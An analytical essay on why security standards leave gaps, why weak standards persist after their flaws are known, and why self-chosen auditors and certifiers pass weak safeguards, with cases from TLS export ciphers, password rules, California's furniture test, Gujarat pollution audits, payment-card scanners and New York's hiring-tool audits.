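In the parallel case, attackers can use either route, so a strong B is worth little while A is weak, and raising A makes B more worthwhile. With the same costs and relief, raising the standard from 50% to 80% increases the share of attacks stopped from about 38% to 59%, while B barely changes. A stricter standard lowers security here only if the standard is already high and the relief is very generous, which in this example means a relief rate above 0.8.

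Lee and colleagues find that excusing the firm from liability lowers social welfare in both cases, even when the regulator picks the best standard available. This is partly because the firm in their model must comply anyway, so the relief does not increase compliance. Legal protection could do more good where adoption is voluntary.

It is harder to say how often real firms behave this way. Lee cites a study by Miller and Tucker which found that organisations that adopted encryption software later reported more data losses, apparently because they grew careless about other protection. This fits the serial case, although the carelessness may have had other causes. *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) describes a model in which a mandatory requirement makes an outside security provider work harder but also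 encourages it to take on more clients, whose systems then depend on one another.

### A mandate that covers part of a network

A rule can also leave a gap by covering only some of the equipment a safeguard depends on, as American rules on caller authentication do. Telephone networks have traditionally accepted whatever number a caller's equipment supplied, which lets fraudsters display a bank's number or a local one. The STIR/SHAKEN standards address this by having the caller's phone company attach a digital signature to the call, which the recipient's company checks.

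In 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the system, and the Federal Communications Commission told large phone companies to have it working by the end of June 2021 in the parts of their networks that used internet technology. Older switching equipment cannot carry the signature, so a call that crosses it can arrive unsigned even if the first company signed it correctly.

Many calls pass through several companies, and a signature is lost if any link along the way cannot carry it. Suppose each call crosses three links, and each link has an independent 80% chance of being able to carry the signature. Only about 51% of calls would arrive with it. The recipient's company could not then treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud, because roughly half of honest calls would lack one too. The company that keeps an old link is little affected, since its own customers' calls still go through.

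Even when a call arrives with a signature at the highest of three levels, the phone company vouches only that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. It does not vouch for the purpose of the call, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get a valid signature. The system is more useful for tracing such a caller afterwards than for stopping the call.

### What three American standards leave open

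The gaps in Dual EC's certification and in caller authentication came to light one at a time. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues searched for gaps systematically by asking what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed a security standard exactly.

Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, read the rules that protect federal tax information line by line. Each worked alone and logged every passage that could lead to poor security. The others then reviewed each issue, and the team kept only those that everyone agreed on. Smaller groups did the same for the payment-card standard (PCI DSS) and one of the electric-grid standards.

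The researchers found 148 issues in the three documents. Some requirements exposed sensitive data, and some were impossible to enforce as written. Others left out necessary steps or were vague enough for two readers to interpret them differently. For example, all three documents had poorly defined time limits and unclear divisions of responsibility.

The team then took 49 of the issues to four outside experts, including one who had co-written the grid standard and a member of the payment-card standards council. The experts confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its effects in practice. They judged another 10 plausible and rejected 3.

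That rate of agreement is high, but it does not carry over to all 148 issues, because the researchers deliberately prioritised the most serious ones when choosing what to show the experts, who had about an hour and a half each. The experts did have some reason to go easy on the standards, since their jobs depended on them. The definition of an issue was also broad, covering anything that might lead to less than ideal security. Many such flaws would not leave open a substantial part of the harm, so the 148 issues should not all be counted as weak safeguards.

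The method assumes that organisations treat standards as checklists, which NIST says was never the intention. All four experts had seen auditors use them that way. One organisation that took part in the study had assigned a tenth of its workforce to compliance alone. Staff who spend their time proving that each requirement is met have less time for problems the standard doesn't mention.

### Do organisations stop at the minimum?

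*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 security professionals in American sectors that provide essential services, such as health care and finance. Only 10 thought that compliance was enough for even a basic level of security, and 37 said their organisations had taken measures beyond what they believed the rules required. Common additions included a second proof of identity at login and regular reviews of who had access to what.

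This counts against the simplest criticism of mandates, that organisations meet the requirement and then stop. It is weaker evidence against the model by Lee and colleagues, in which a firm still spends something on the unregulated control but less than it otherwise would. A one-time survey cannot show what the 37 organisations would have done without the rules.

The answers may also make the organisations look better than they are. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, mailing lists, social media and recommendations from other participants, which probably favoured people who take security seriously. The researchers could only spot-check whether a measure went beyond the rules. Participants also described extra measures that their organisations managed badly or let go out of date. Some organisations had added protection only after an incident, and others to save money.

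More recent discussions with practitioners suggest that organisations often need a mandate before they act at all, and that they may then do little. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies about the security of purchased software. One topic was the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a buyer quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program. A 2021 presidential order called for government suppliers to provide one.

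The officials were unsure how to promote safer software development without regulation. Yet some suppliers were sending partial component lists or saying they could not produce one, and different tools still generated different lists for the same program. Companies at earlier meetings had called such requirements "mere checkmarks" and said that firms did the minimum. One official was more hopeful and expected the lists to embarrass suppliers into replacing outdated components. That could happen only if buyers read the lists, and one participant who did was frustrated by the quality of the data and the tools.

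Officials also discussed a form on which a supplier's chief executive declares that the company follows secure development practices. One official compared the form to a kitchen inspection, because a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food. The form gives evidence of how the company works but little direct information about the product.

For *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, Katulić, Sumina and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups with 11 people from Croatian companies that install industrial control systems. They asked about NIS2, a European Union law that tightens security duties for important industries. Some participants expected the law to increase spending on security, while others expected their clients to do as little as possible, as cheaply as possible. These were predictions from a small group, and most clients would not yet have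 felt the law's full effect. The installers also said that the protection they already encountered in factories and power systems was mostly general-purpose, such as firewalls, and that measures designed for industrial equipment were less common.

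## Why do weak standards stay in use after their flaws are known?

Weak standards often stay in use because whoever switches first pays for the change, while most of the benefit comes later or goes to someone else. Economists described this problem in the 1980s, and it explains a good deal about web encryption and card payments. It is less useful for explaining why many universities have kept password rules that they would save money by dropping, and it explains very little about why a Californian furniture test lasted 38 years.

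### Why firms wait for each other

A replacement must work with or displace the installed base, which is the equipment and software already in use. Because of the network effect, even a poor technology is worth having if all of a firm's partners use it.

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether the benefits of compatibility can trap an industry in a standard when a better one is available. They found that this cannot happen if the firms all want the same thing and know it. If two firms would both gain by switching together, the second will follow once the first has switched, because otherwise it would be left alone on the old standard. The first firm knows this, so it switches.

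The trap appears when firms are unsure about each other. In an invented example, each of two firms gains $1m if both switch and loses $2m if it switches alone. A firm that puts the chance of the other following at *p* expects to gain

*p × $1m − (1 − p) × $2m*

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. If each firm puts the chance at 60%, both stay where they are, even though each would have followed the other. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". Two firms could solve it with a phone call. Thousands of shops, banks and software makers, some of which prefer the old standard, would find it much harder.

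*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines changes of standard that have to happen gradually, for example because equipment wears out at different times. Early adopters can't work with most other users during the transition, so it is harder for them than for those who switch later. This also favours the old standard.

The same model also shows that an industry can switch too readily, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum". People who own old equipment lose partners as newcomers choose the new standard, and the newcomers have no reason to count that loss. A slow change is therefore not proof that something has gone wrong. Farrell and Saloner also found that announcing a product in advance can be critical to which standard wins, presumably because some buyers wait for it instead of joining the installed base. A published retirement date for an old standard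 probably has a similar effect, if people believe it.

### Security that works only in company

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, applied this reasoning to security. In their model, a user adopts a protocol only when its benefit to her, which depends on who already has it, exceeds her cost. Adoption may therefore never begin, even if everyone would gain from having the protocol.

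One version of the model uses the formula

*benefit = ln(1 + (eᴹ − 1) × x)*

where *x* is the share of users who have adopted and *M* is the benefit to each user when everyone has. Suppose the protocol would eventually be worth $3,000 to each user (so *M* is 3, in thousands). If it costs $1,000 to adopt, it pays for itself once about 9% of users have it. If it costs $2,000, the tipping point rises to about 33%. The formula comes from a general theory of how networks gain value, so these numbers illustrate the problem and don't predict the fate of any real protocol.

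A further difficulty with protocols that prove who sent a message is that a missing signature may only mean the sender hasn't adopted the system. Phone companies face this problem with unsigned calls. In Ozment and Schechter's example of signed email, a user who accepts unsigned messages gets little protection from forgers, but one who rejects them stops receiving email from everyone who hasn't adopted signing yet.

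The most direct remedy is to fine everyone who does not adopt the protocol. Compelling a smaller group can also be enough, if that takes the protocol past its tipping point. Some technologies reach that point without compulsion because one large organisation can use them internally, as when companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. Other possibilities are subsidies, agreements to switch together, and bundling the protocol with something that early users want anyway.

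A mandate can leave some users worse off even when it benefits users as a whole. Ozment and Schechter point out that whoever imposes it must then either pay those users' costs or expect them to resist.

### When a website drops an old cipher

Web protocols usually allow old and new methods to run side by side. This makes the new method much easier to adopt, but somebody still has to remove the old one.

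A hypothetical website has $10m in yearly sales, and 8% of its customers have only old software that supports nothing better than a weak cipher, or method of encryption. If the site drops the cipher, it loses $0.8m in yearly sales. If it keeps the cipher, attacks cost it an expected $0.2m a year. It therefore waits until fewer than 2% of its customers depend on the cipher, when less than $0.2m of sales is at stake. If that share shrinks by a quarter each year, the wait is five years.

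When the site should drop the cipher depends on whether it counts lost sales or lost profit. If it makes a 20% profit on each sale, the customers with old software bring in only $0.16m of profit, and the site should drop the cipher immediately. Waiting makes sense for a business whose extra sales cost it almost nothing, such as one that sells software subscriptions, or for a manager whose bonus depends on revenue.

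It also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose attacks cost customers and banks another $0.6m a year, making $0.8m in total. Even if every lost sale counted in full, everyone together would be better off dropping the cipher as soon as the old share fell below 8%. The site waits five more years because it bears only a quarter of the damage. (This assumes that the damage doesn't shrink along with the old share, which is roughly right if attackers can push customers with modern software onto the old cipher.)

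Each site that waits also gives its customers less reason to upgrade. The best argument for a common deadline is that if every site dropped the cipher on the same day, many customers would update their software rather than give up online shopping, and each site would lose far less than $0.8m.

### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so the designers of SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, included weakened options for products sold abroad. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, according to Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*.

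The weak options outlasted the rules. *The TLS Protocol* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006), version 1.1 of the standard, called these options "unacceptably weak" and banned their use in connections under the new version. But it still let browsers offer them to reach older servers. Four years later, Dimcev (2010) quoted the passage to a software project's mailing list in *GnuTLS 2.8.6 vs RFC 4346 stringent EXPORT cipher suites condition*.

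In spring 2015, researchers published two attacks that forced modern browsers to use export-grade encryption with servers that still accepted it. Until then, accepting it might have seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer chose it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the attacks, called Logjam.

1. The attacker sits between the browser and the website, and changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
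2. The server replies with weak numbers for agreeing a key, and signs them. The signature does not cover which type of encryption the server has chosen.
3. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary encryption, and the browser accepts it.
4. The attacker works out the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

After a week of preparation, the last step took about 70 seconds. The attacker had to prepare only once for each prime number that servers used, and two primes covered 92% of the vulnerable popular sites. An option kept for a few people with very old software therefore put other users at risk.

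The other attack, FREAK, used a different export option. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) ran a website tracking the attack and scanned the internet daily. When researchers announced FREAK on 3 March 2015, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak option. The share had fallen to 6.5% in a later count on the same website, but among the million most popular domains it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

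Customers with old software can't have been the main obstacle for the servers that changed so quickly. Many operators had probably never made a decision about the weak option. The most common weak prime in Logjam was written into many versions of Apache, a widely used web server program, so an operator could have inherited the option without knowing it was there, although the people who wrote the 2006 standard certainly knew about it. The popular sites may have held back because they had more customers with old software to lose, but the scans didn't record the reasons for a server's settings.

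The following year, David Adrian, one of the researchers, told Threatpost (2016) that fixing either problem meant changing a list of ciphers, which was not difficult, and that only about 1% of servers still supported the option used in Logjam. A third attack, DROWN, relied on an even older version of SSL, and 16% of servers were still exposed to it some months after its discovery. Adrian explained that the old version might be running on a different machine or in a different country.

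Operators had to make the change, which mostly took staff time. Delaying it helped customers on very old software and the sites that served them, but left everyone else at risk. The harm may have been small. Adrian thought it unlikely that anyone had used the attacks, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK.

*Reconciling Multiple Objectives* treats the export options as an example of a wider pattern in which protocols keep gaining features until some cause a failure. The list of options tends to grow because adding one helps whoever asked for it, while removing one may annoy somebody.

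### WEP and early TLS in the payment-card rules

The card industry announced its phase-out of WEP seven years after the flaws became known. Shops could not install new WEP networks after March 2009 and had to stop using existing ones by the end of June 2010.

Switching to the newer encryption cost shops money because some older tills and hand-held scanners could not run it and needed replacing. Shops that put off the switch, such as TJX, gained from the delay, but banks bore part of the cost when they later had to reissue stolen cards.

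The card industry's security council went through much the same process with early TLS, mainly TLS 1.0, which dates from 1999. Two researchers demonstrated an attack on TLS 1.0 in 2011, and in October 2014 Google researchers published a more damaging one against its predecessor, SSL 3.0. In April 2015 the council said that SSL and early TLS no longer counted as strong encryption. It barred merchants from using them in new systems and gave them until 30 June 2016 to stop using them in existing ones.

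In December 2015 the council moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. It said the switch had proved technically simple, but merchants, payment processors and banks had raised business problems, and it did not want merchants to have to turn customers away. The council was making the same calculation as the invented website, but for a whole industry. Some card terminals could continue without switching after the 2018 deadline if known attacks did not work against them.

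Extending a deadline rewards those who wait. A shop that had already spent money to meet the 2016 date gained nothing over a competitor that hadn't, and both had reason to doubt the next deadline. The council did keep the 2016 date for payment processors, which had to offer a newer version of TLS by then, so merchants who were ready to switch had somebody to connect to. This requirement resembles Ozment and Schechter's idea of compelling a smaller group first, and it put the obligation on the companies in the middle of the network, where it would do the most good.

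The extra two years probably did much less harm than the years when the card rules still allowed WEP. An attacker exploiting early TLS had to intercept a customer's connection to a website and make the customer's browser send many requests, and would learn only a little about one person. A thief who broke a WEP key could get into a shop's network, and from there into the retailer's central records.

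### Password rules

A rule that each organisation can drop on its own should be easier to retire, since no customer has to upgrade anything. In 2004 NIST advised Americans to use complicated passwords and change them regularly. Companies and universities turned this advice into rules requiring passwords to contain certain kinds of character and expire after a fixed time.

People respond predictably to rules that require mixed characters and regular password changes. Someone who would have chosen "password" may choose "Password1!" instead, then increase the number at the next forced change. In a 2010 study, researchers tried to work out people's new passwords from their old ones. They guessed 41% of the new passwords with unlimited offline attempts and 17% when guessing online.

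NIST reversed its password advice in 2017. It said organisations should not impose character rules or require regular changes, but must still force a change if there is evidence that somebody has stolen a password. Bill Burr, who led the work on the original guidance, told the Wall Street Journal that year that he regretted much of it. NIST strengthened "should not" to "shall not" in its 2025 revision.

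Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, checked the published policies of 135 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada as of May 2025, eight years after the reversal. The table gives the share of institutions in each group. (A second proof of identity means something like an approval on the user's phone.)

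| Practice | NIST's advice since 2017 | Required for everyone | Required for some | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity | For | 70% | 11% | 4% |
| Regular password changes | Against | 27% | 10% | 13% |
| Character rules | Against | 46% | 10% | 13% |
| Security questions | Against | 26% | 4% | 11% |

Most of the universities had followed some security advice by adding a second proof of identity, but many did so without removing the old rules.

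These figures describe written policies, which may differ from what the computers enforce. The researchers emailed 100 of the institutions to check and got only four useful replies, all supporting their data. They expect compliance to be worse elsewhere, because they chose institutions near the top of national rankings, which probably have more money and staff than most.

The effort of switching does not explain the delay very well. Dropping forced password changes takes some work at first, but afterwards users spend less time inventing passwords and support staff spend less time resetting them. Apthorpe and colleagues point out that the incentives favour the newer advice. They suspect that this advice has not reached many of the people who set the policies, or that some of those people wrongly believe they are up to date.

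That can't be the whole explanation either, because one institution publicly answered the question of why it was introducing password changes when they were no longer best practice. It said that expiry limits how long an attacker can use a stolen account. This argument is reasonable, since on the 2010 study's figures, an attacker guessing online would have failed to recover 83% of the new passwords. But the institution would still have to weigh that benefit against the weaker passwords people choose when they know they must soon change them, and it gave no sign of having done so.

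A 2023 study of three German companies, which Apthorpe and colleagues summarise, found other reasons for keeping expiry. Some organisations still thought it improved security, and others kept it while they introduced a second proof of identity. Some worked in industries such as finance, where other rules still required it.

Someone who removes a password rule may also take a personal risk. If a break-in follows, colleagues can blame the person who relaxed the policy, whereas nobody is likely to lose a job for leaving it alone. The IT department pays for the change, while users would get most of the benefit. Delay helps hardly anyone except staff who would rather not defend a decision.

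### California's furniture test

A rule can also last because somebody profits from it. California's Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), which took effect in 1975, required the foam inside upholstered furniture to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers usually passed the test by adding flame-retardant chemicals to the foam. Because California was such a large market, many companies sold the same furniture nationwide. In 2012 a team led by the chemist Heather Stapleton reported flame retardants in 85% of the 102 American sofas it tested.

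The test used bare foam, but on a sofa the cover catches fire first, and by the time the fire reaches the foam it is much larger than the test flame. In 1983 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) burned furniture with and without treated foam. Once alight, both kinds reached about the same peak heat in about the same time. A flame test also does little to address smouldering cigarettes, which started many of the deadliest furniture fires.

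Later research linked some of the chemicals to hormone disruption and harm to children's development. But California kept the test for thirty years after the 1983 results.

The companies that sold flame retardants had the most to lose from a change. In its 2012 series *Playing with Fire*, the Chicago Tribune reported that the three largest, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL, had funded a group called Citizens for Fire Safety, which opposed attempts in the state legislature to change the rule. A burn surgeon who testified in support of flame retardants described a baby fatally burned on a pillow that lacked them, but the newspaper could find no record of such a case.

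Governor Jerry Brown ordered a revision the following month. The state adopted the replacement, TB 117-2013, in November 2013 and made it compulsory in January 2015. It tests whether the cover and the materials beneath it resist a smouldering cigarette, and manufacturers can pass without flame retardants. Chemtura sued to bring back a flame test and lost in 2014.

The theory of delayed switching explains little of this case, because a sofa does not have to be compatible with other people's sofas. Furniture makers stood to save money on chemicals, so the change mainly cost the chemical companies. Households and firefighters bore most of the harm from the delay, but each of them had far less at stake than a company whose product the rule effectively required. This difference in stakes probably explains more of the thirty-year delay than any confusion about the science.

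### How long the changes took

| Standard | Flaw published | Standard changed | Practice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade encryption | 1990s (weak by design) | 2006 | 2015–16 |
| WEP in the card rules | 2001 | 2008 | 2010 (deadline) |
| Early TLS in the card rules | 2011 | 2015 | 2018 (deadline) |
| Forced password changes | 2010 | 2017 | Still incomplete in 2025 |
| TB 117 | 1983 | 2013 | 2015 (deadline) |

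The deadlines are the dates by which a rule required the change, and some organisations will have missed them. The dates in the first column are partly a matter of judgement, since doubts about forced password changes began before 2010.

The delays occurred at different stages. For TB 117, nearly all of the delay came before California changed the standard, and manufacturers then had little more than a year to comply. Export-grade encryption and password-change rules stayed in use after the experts had revised their advice. The state could bar non-compliant furniture from sale and the card networks could fine merchants, but NIST has no comparable power over a private university.

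Standards are slow to change for several reasons besides lobbying. A standards body may doubt that a flaw matters in practice, as NIST did with Dual EC for more than six years. Researchers who find a flaw also often have no established way to report it.

### The case for changing slowly

Cutting off old equipment harms the people who own it. If a bank's website stops accepting the encryption on a ten-year-old phone, a customer who can't afford a new phone can no longer use the site. Similarly, if a site drops login codes sent by text message before its customers have anything better, they are left with only a password.

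Small firms have a separate complaint, because an upgrade often costs them nearly as much as it costs a large firm. Suppose a new payment system costs $20,000 and prevents losses worth 0.1% of sales. A retailer with $10m in annual sales saves $10,000 a year and recovers the cost in two years. A shop with $500,000 in sales saves $500 a year and needs 40 years to recover it. It makes sense to let the shop wait until its equipment needs replacing anyway, unless thieves learn that small shops are easy targets. The staged ban on WEP partly met this concern by barring new installations while giving existing users another fifteen months.

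A hurried replacement can also turn out to be just as weak. After the 2011 attack on early TLS, security firms advised websites to switch to a cipher called RC4, which the attack did not affect. WEP had also used RC4, though its best-known flaws came partly from how it used the cipher. In 2013 researchers published attacks on RC4 in TLS, and in 2015 the internet's standards body banned RC4 from TLS connections. Similarly, when furniture manufacturers stopped using one family of flame retardants around 2005, some switched to a chemical that clothing companies had removed from children's pyjamas in the 1970s because of concerns about cancer.

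These are good reasons to test a replacement and give people time to install it, but they apply much less to a rule that needs no replacement. A university can stop forcing people to change their passwords without asking anyone to buy new equipment. Most of the institutions in the study already have a second proof of identity in place, which might make up for any lost protection.

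## Why do audits and certificates pass weak safeguards?

Organisations usually choose and pay their own auditors. Standards allow some weak safeguards, which even an honest auditor must pass, but auditors also pass faults that the standards forbid.

An organisation often wants a certificate for its side benefits, such as keeping its account with the bank that processes its card payments. A strict auditor costs it more in fees and repairs, and might refuse the certificate. Unless customers can tell strict certificates from lenient ones, or the organisation bears enough of the losses to want the truth, it will tend to prefer a lenient auditor. In every market known to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), the audited company hired its own auditor. Their experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when someone else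 hires the auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures what comes out of the chimney and waste pipe, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

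Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Because the regulator did little with the reports, industry had gone to court to have the audit requirement removed, without success.

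The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

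The researchers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported soot and dust from chimneys above the legal limit at 7% of plants, but the repeat readings found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the repeat readings found only 19%. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because reporting a narrow pass without measuring cost the auditors less than taking a real reading.

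Under the old system, about 29% of audit readings across all the pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. But for soot and dust, auditors under the new system still put 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

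About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's enforcement probably explains this pattern, because an honest audit was unlikely to bring a severe penalty for a plant slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

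Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the results are good evidence that the package of changes caused the improvement, though not of which change mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but it began for every plant in the scheme at the same time. The size of the fall in emissions is less certain, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people repeating the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

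### What payment-card scanners miss

Most online shops are never audited on site. The payment-card standard generally requires an on-site audit only for merchants with more than a million card transactions a year. Smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website remotely every quarter.

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) examines the longest questionnaire for merchants. Of its 340 questions, 271 concern company policies or what the merchant's software can do, and no outsider can check those answers automatically. A scanner can check the answers to only 31 questions, so the bank that receives the form has to trust the merchant on about nine tenths of them. The paper found no direct legal penalty in the United States for answering falsely, although a card company may fine a merchant if a theft later exposes the problem.

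To test the scanners, they built a working online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws. An outsider could detect 29 of these, and the rules required shops to fix 26 of the 29 before certification. They hired six scanning services, fixed only what each one demanded, and scanned again until the shop passed. The table shows how many of the 29 flaws each service found, and how many remained when it certified the shop. (The researchers used numbers instead of names because some of the companies forbid customers to publish test results.)

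| Scanner | Price | On the card council's approved list | Flaws found | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because the cheaper service used the dearer one's scanning system.

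Some of the flaws were missed because they were hard to find. None of the six found the flaws in the login pages that would let an attacker send commands to the shop's database, although each sent the site between 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Of four specialist website scanners, only one found either of these flaws.

Other flaws got through after the scanner had found them. All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. Under the scanning guidelines this is an automatic failure, but only scanners 2 and 5 insisted on a fix. Rahaman and colleagues judged that five of the six had broken the guidelines by letting such faults through. They point out that a lenient scanner may earn more, because shops get frustrated when they fail. This is plausible, but unlike the Gujarat experiment, the test did not vary who paid, so it doesn't show why the scanners let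 the faults through.

A shop that wanted a strict scanner would have trouble finding one because the scanning companies forbid published comparisons. The card council does police the companies to some extent. It tests scanners before approving them, keeps changing the tests so that companies can't learn the answers, and warns or removes some companies after complaints. A strict scanner can also make extra work for the shop. Scanner 2, the best of the six, mistook an ordinary currency menu for a serious flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to get their certificate.

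Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shops for 17 of the flaws and found that 86% had at least one that should have blocked certification. This part of the study was observational, and the researchers assumed that the shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but did not see the certificates. The 86% figure also depends partly on one common flaw, since 63% of the sites loaded program code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. Without that flaw, the figure would be lower but still at least 43%, because that many shops had two or more of the serious flaws. The scanners may have missed these flaws or let them pass, or the banks may not have read the reports.

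### Certified in September, breached in November

Auditors certified in September 2013 that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Thieves broke in that November and then stole the details of 40 million payment cards.

A certificate describes an organisation on the day of the audit. Stevens and colleagues note that many organisations do their compliance work shortly before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. A company that meets the standard only for the month before and the month after a yearly audit will pass every year, despite being below the standard for the other ten months. An unannounced visit on a random date would catch it five times out of six. Even in Gujarat, plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls just for that day, since only the repeat visits were unannounced.

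Target's case can't show how common the problem is. Card rules apply to every merchant, so almost any large retailer that suffers a theft will have had a certificate at some point. The two dates also don't show whether the auditors missed a fault, the standard allowed it, or Target's security got worse in the weeks between them.

### Why a seal can attract the wrong applicants

A lenient certificate can also mislead through the kind of organisation that applies for it. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, took a list of more than 500,000 popular websites and looked up their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that warned people about unsafe sites. SiteAdvisor's data marked 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he allowed for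 a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. (He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

In the 2011 journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman blamed adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it should keep out. The used-car market discussed earlier is another example.

In an invented example, a seal costs $1,000 a year. A well-known honest shop would gain $500 from it, because customers trust the shop already. An obscure, dishonest one would gain $3,000. If the reviewers approve everybody, only the dishonest shop applies. If they reject 12% of dishonest applicants and keep the fee, the dishonest shop still expects to gain

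*0.88 × $3,000 − $1,000 = $1,640*

The reviewers would have to reject more than two thirds of such applicants before applying stopped being worthwhile.

The 12% average failure rate for applicants comes from TRUSTe's (2006) reply to an earlier version of the study. TRUSTe disputed the study's conclusion and said that every site it certified had to change something first. Both sides could be right, because the review may have improved each site that went through it, while the sites that applied were worse than average to begin with. Edelman's comparison is observational and can't separate those effects. For a customer deciding whether to trust a site, though, the seal was on average a bad sign, but only a slight one, because about 95% of the sites with the seal were not on the untrustworthy list.

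### Certified apps for connected devices

The same arrangement has spread to internet-connected household devices, such as cameras. *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, by Mandal, Ami and colleagues, describes how a manufacturer picks and pays a licensed laboratory to certify its product. To get its licence, the laboratory must show that it has suitable facilities and procedures, but not that it finds flaws. Nobody routinely repeats the laboratory's work, whereas engineering colleges repeated the auditors' work in Gujarat.

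Researchers examined 11 certified phone apps that control such devices, looking mainly for 10 common mistakes in the use of encryption, and found 35 flaws in 9 of them. They found 22 flaws in 8 of 11 similar apps without a certificate. This suggests that buyers could learn little about this kind of flaw from the certificate. It doesn't show that certification made the apps worse, since the samples are tiny and the rates were similar for most kinds of mistake.

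Some of the flaws were serious. One app's login process could let an eavesdropper steal the user's password and take over the connected devices. Another app contained code that built the name of a weak encryption setting from pieces of a strong one's name, apparently so that an inspector would mistake it for the strong one. A laboratory that assumes its client is honest would probably miss this.

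Mandal and colleagues could not establish that any of the flawed apps had broken the standard. Phrases in it such as "where possible" let a developer justify almost anything, so the laboratory may have done its job correctly. Even so, the 173 users they surveyed overwhelmingly trusted certified apps.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City applied the audit model to AI in Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but one of those two still chooses and pays the auditor.

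The audit only compares how often the tool selects candidates from different groups. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the share of candidates selected by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply. The law also does not require the auditor to look at age or disability. Nor does the auditor have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and a tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group.

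Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several is not covered, and candidates have no way to check that claim.

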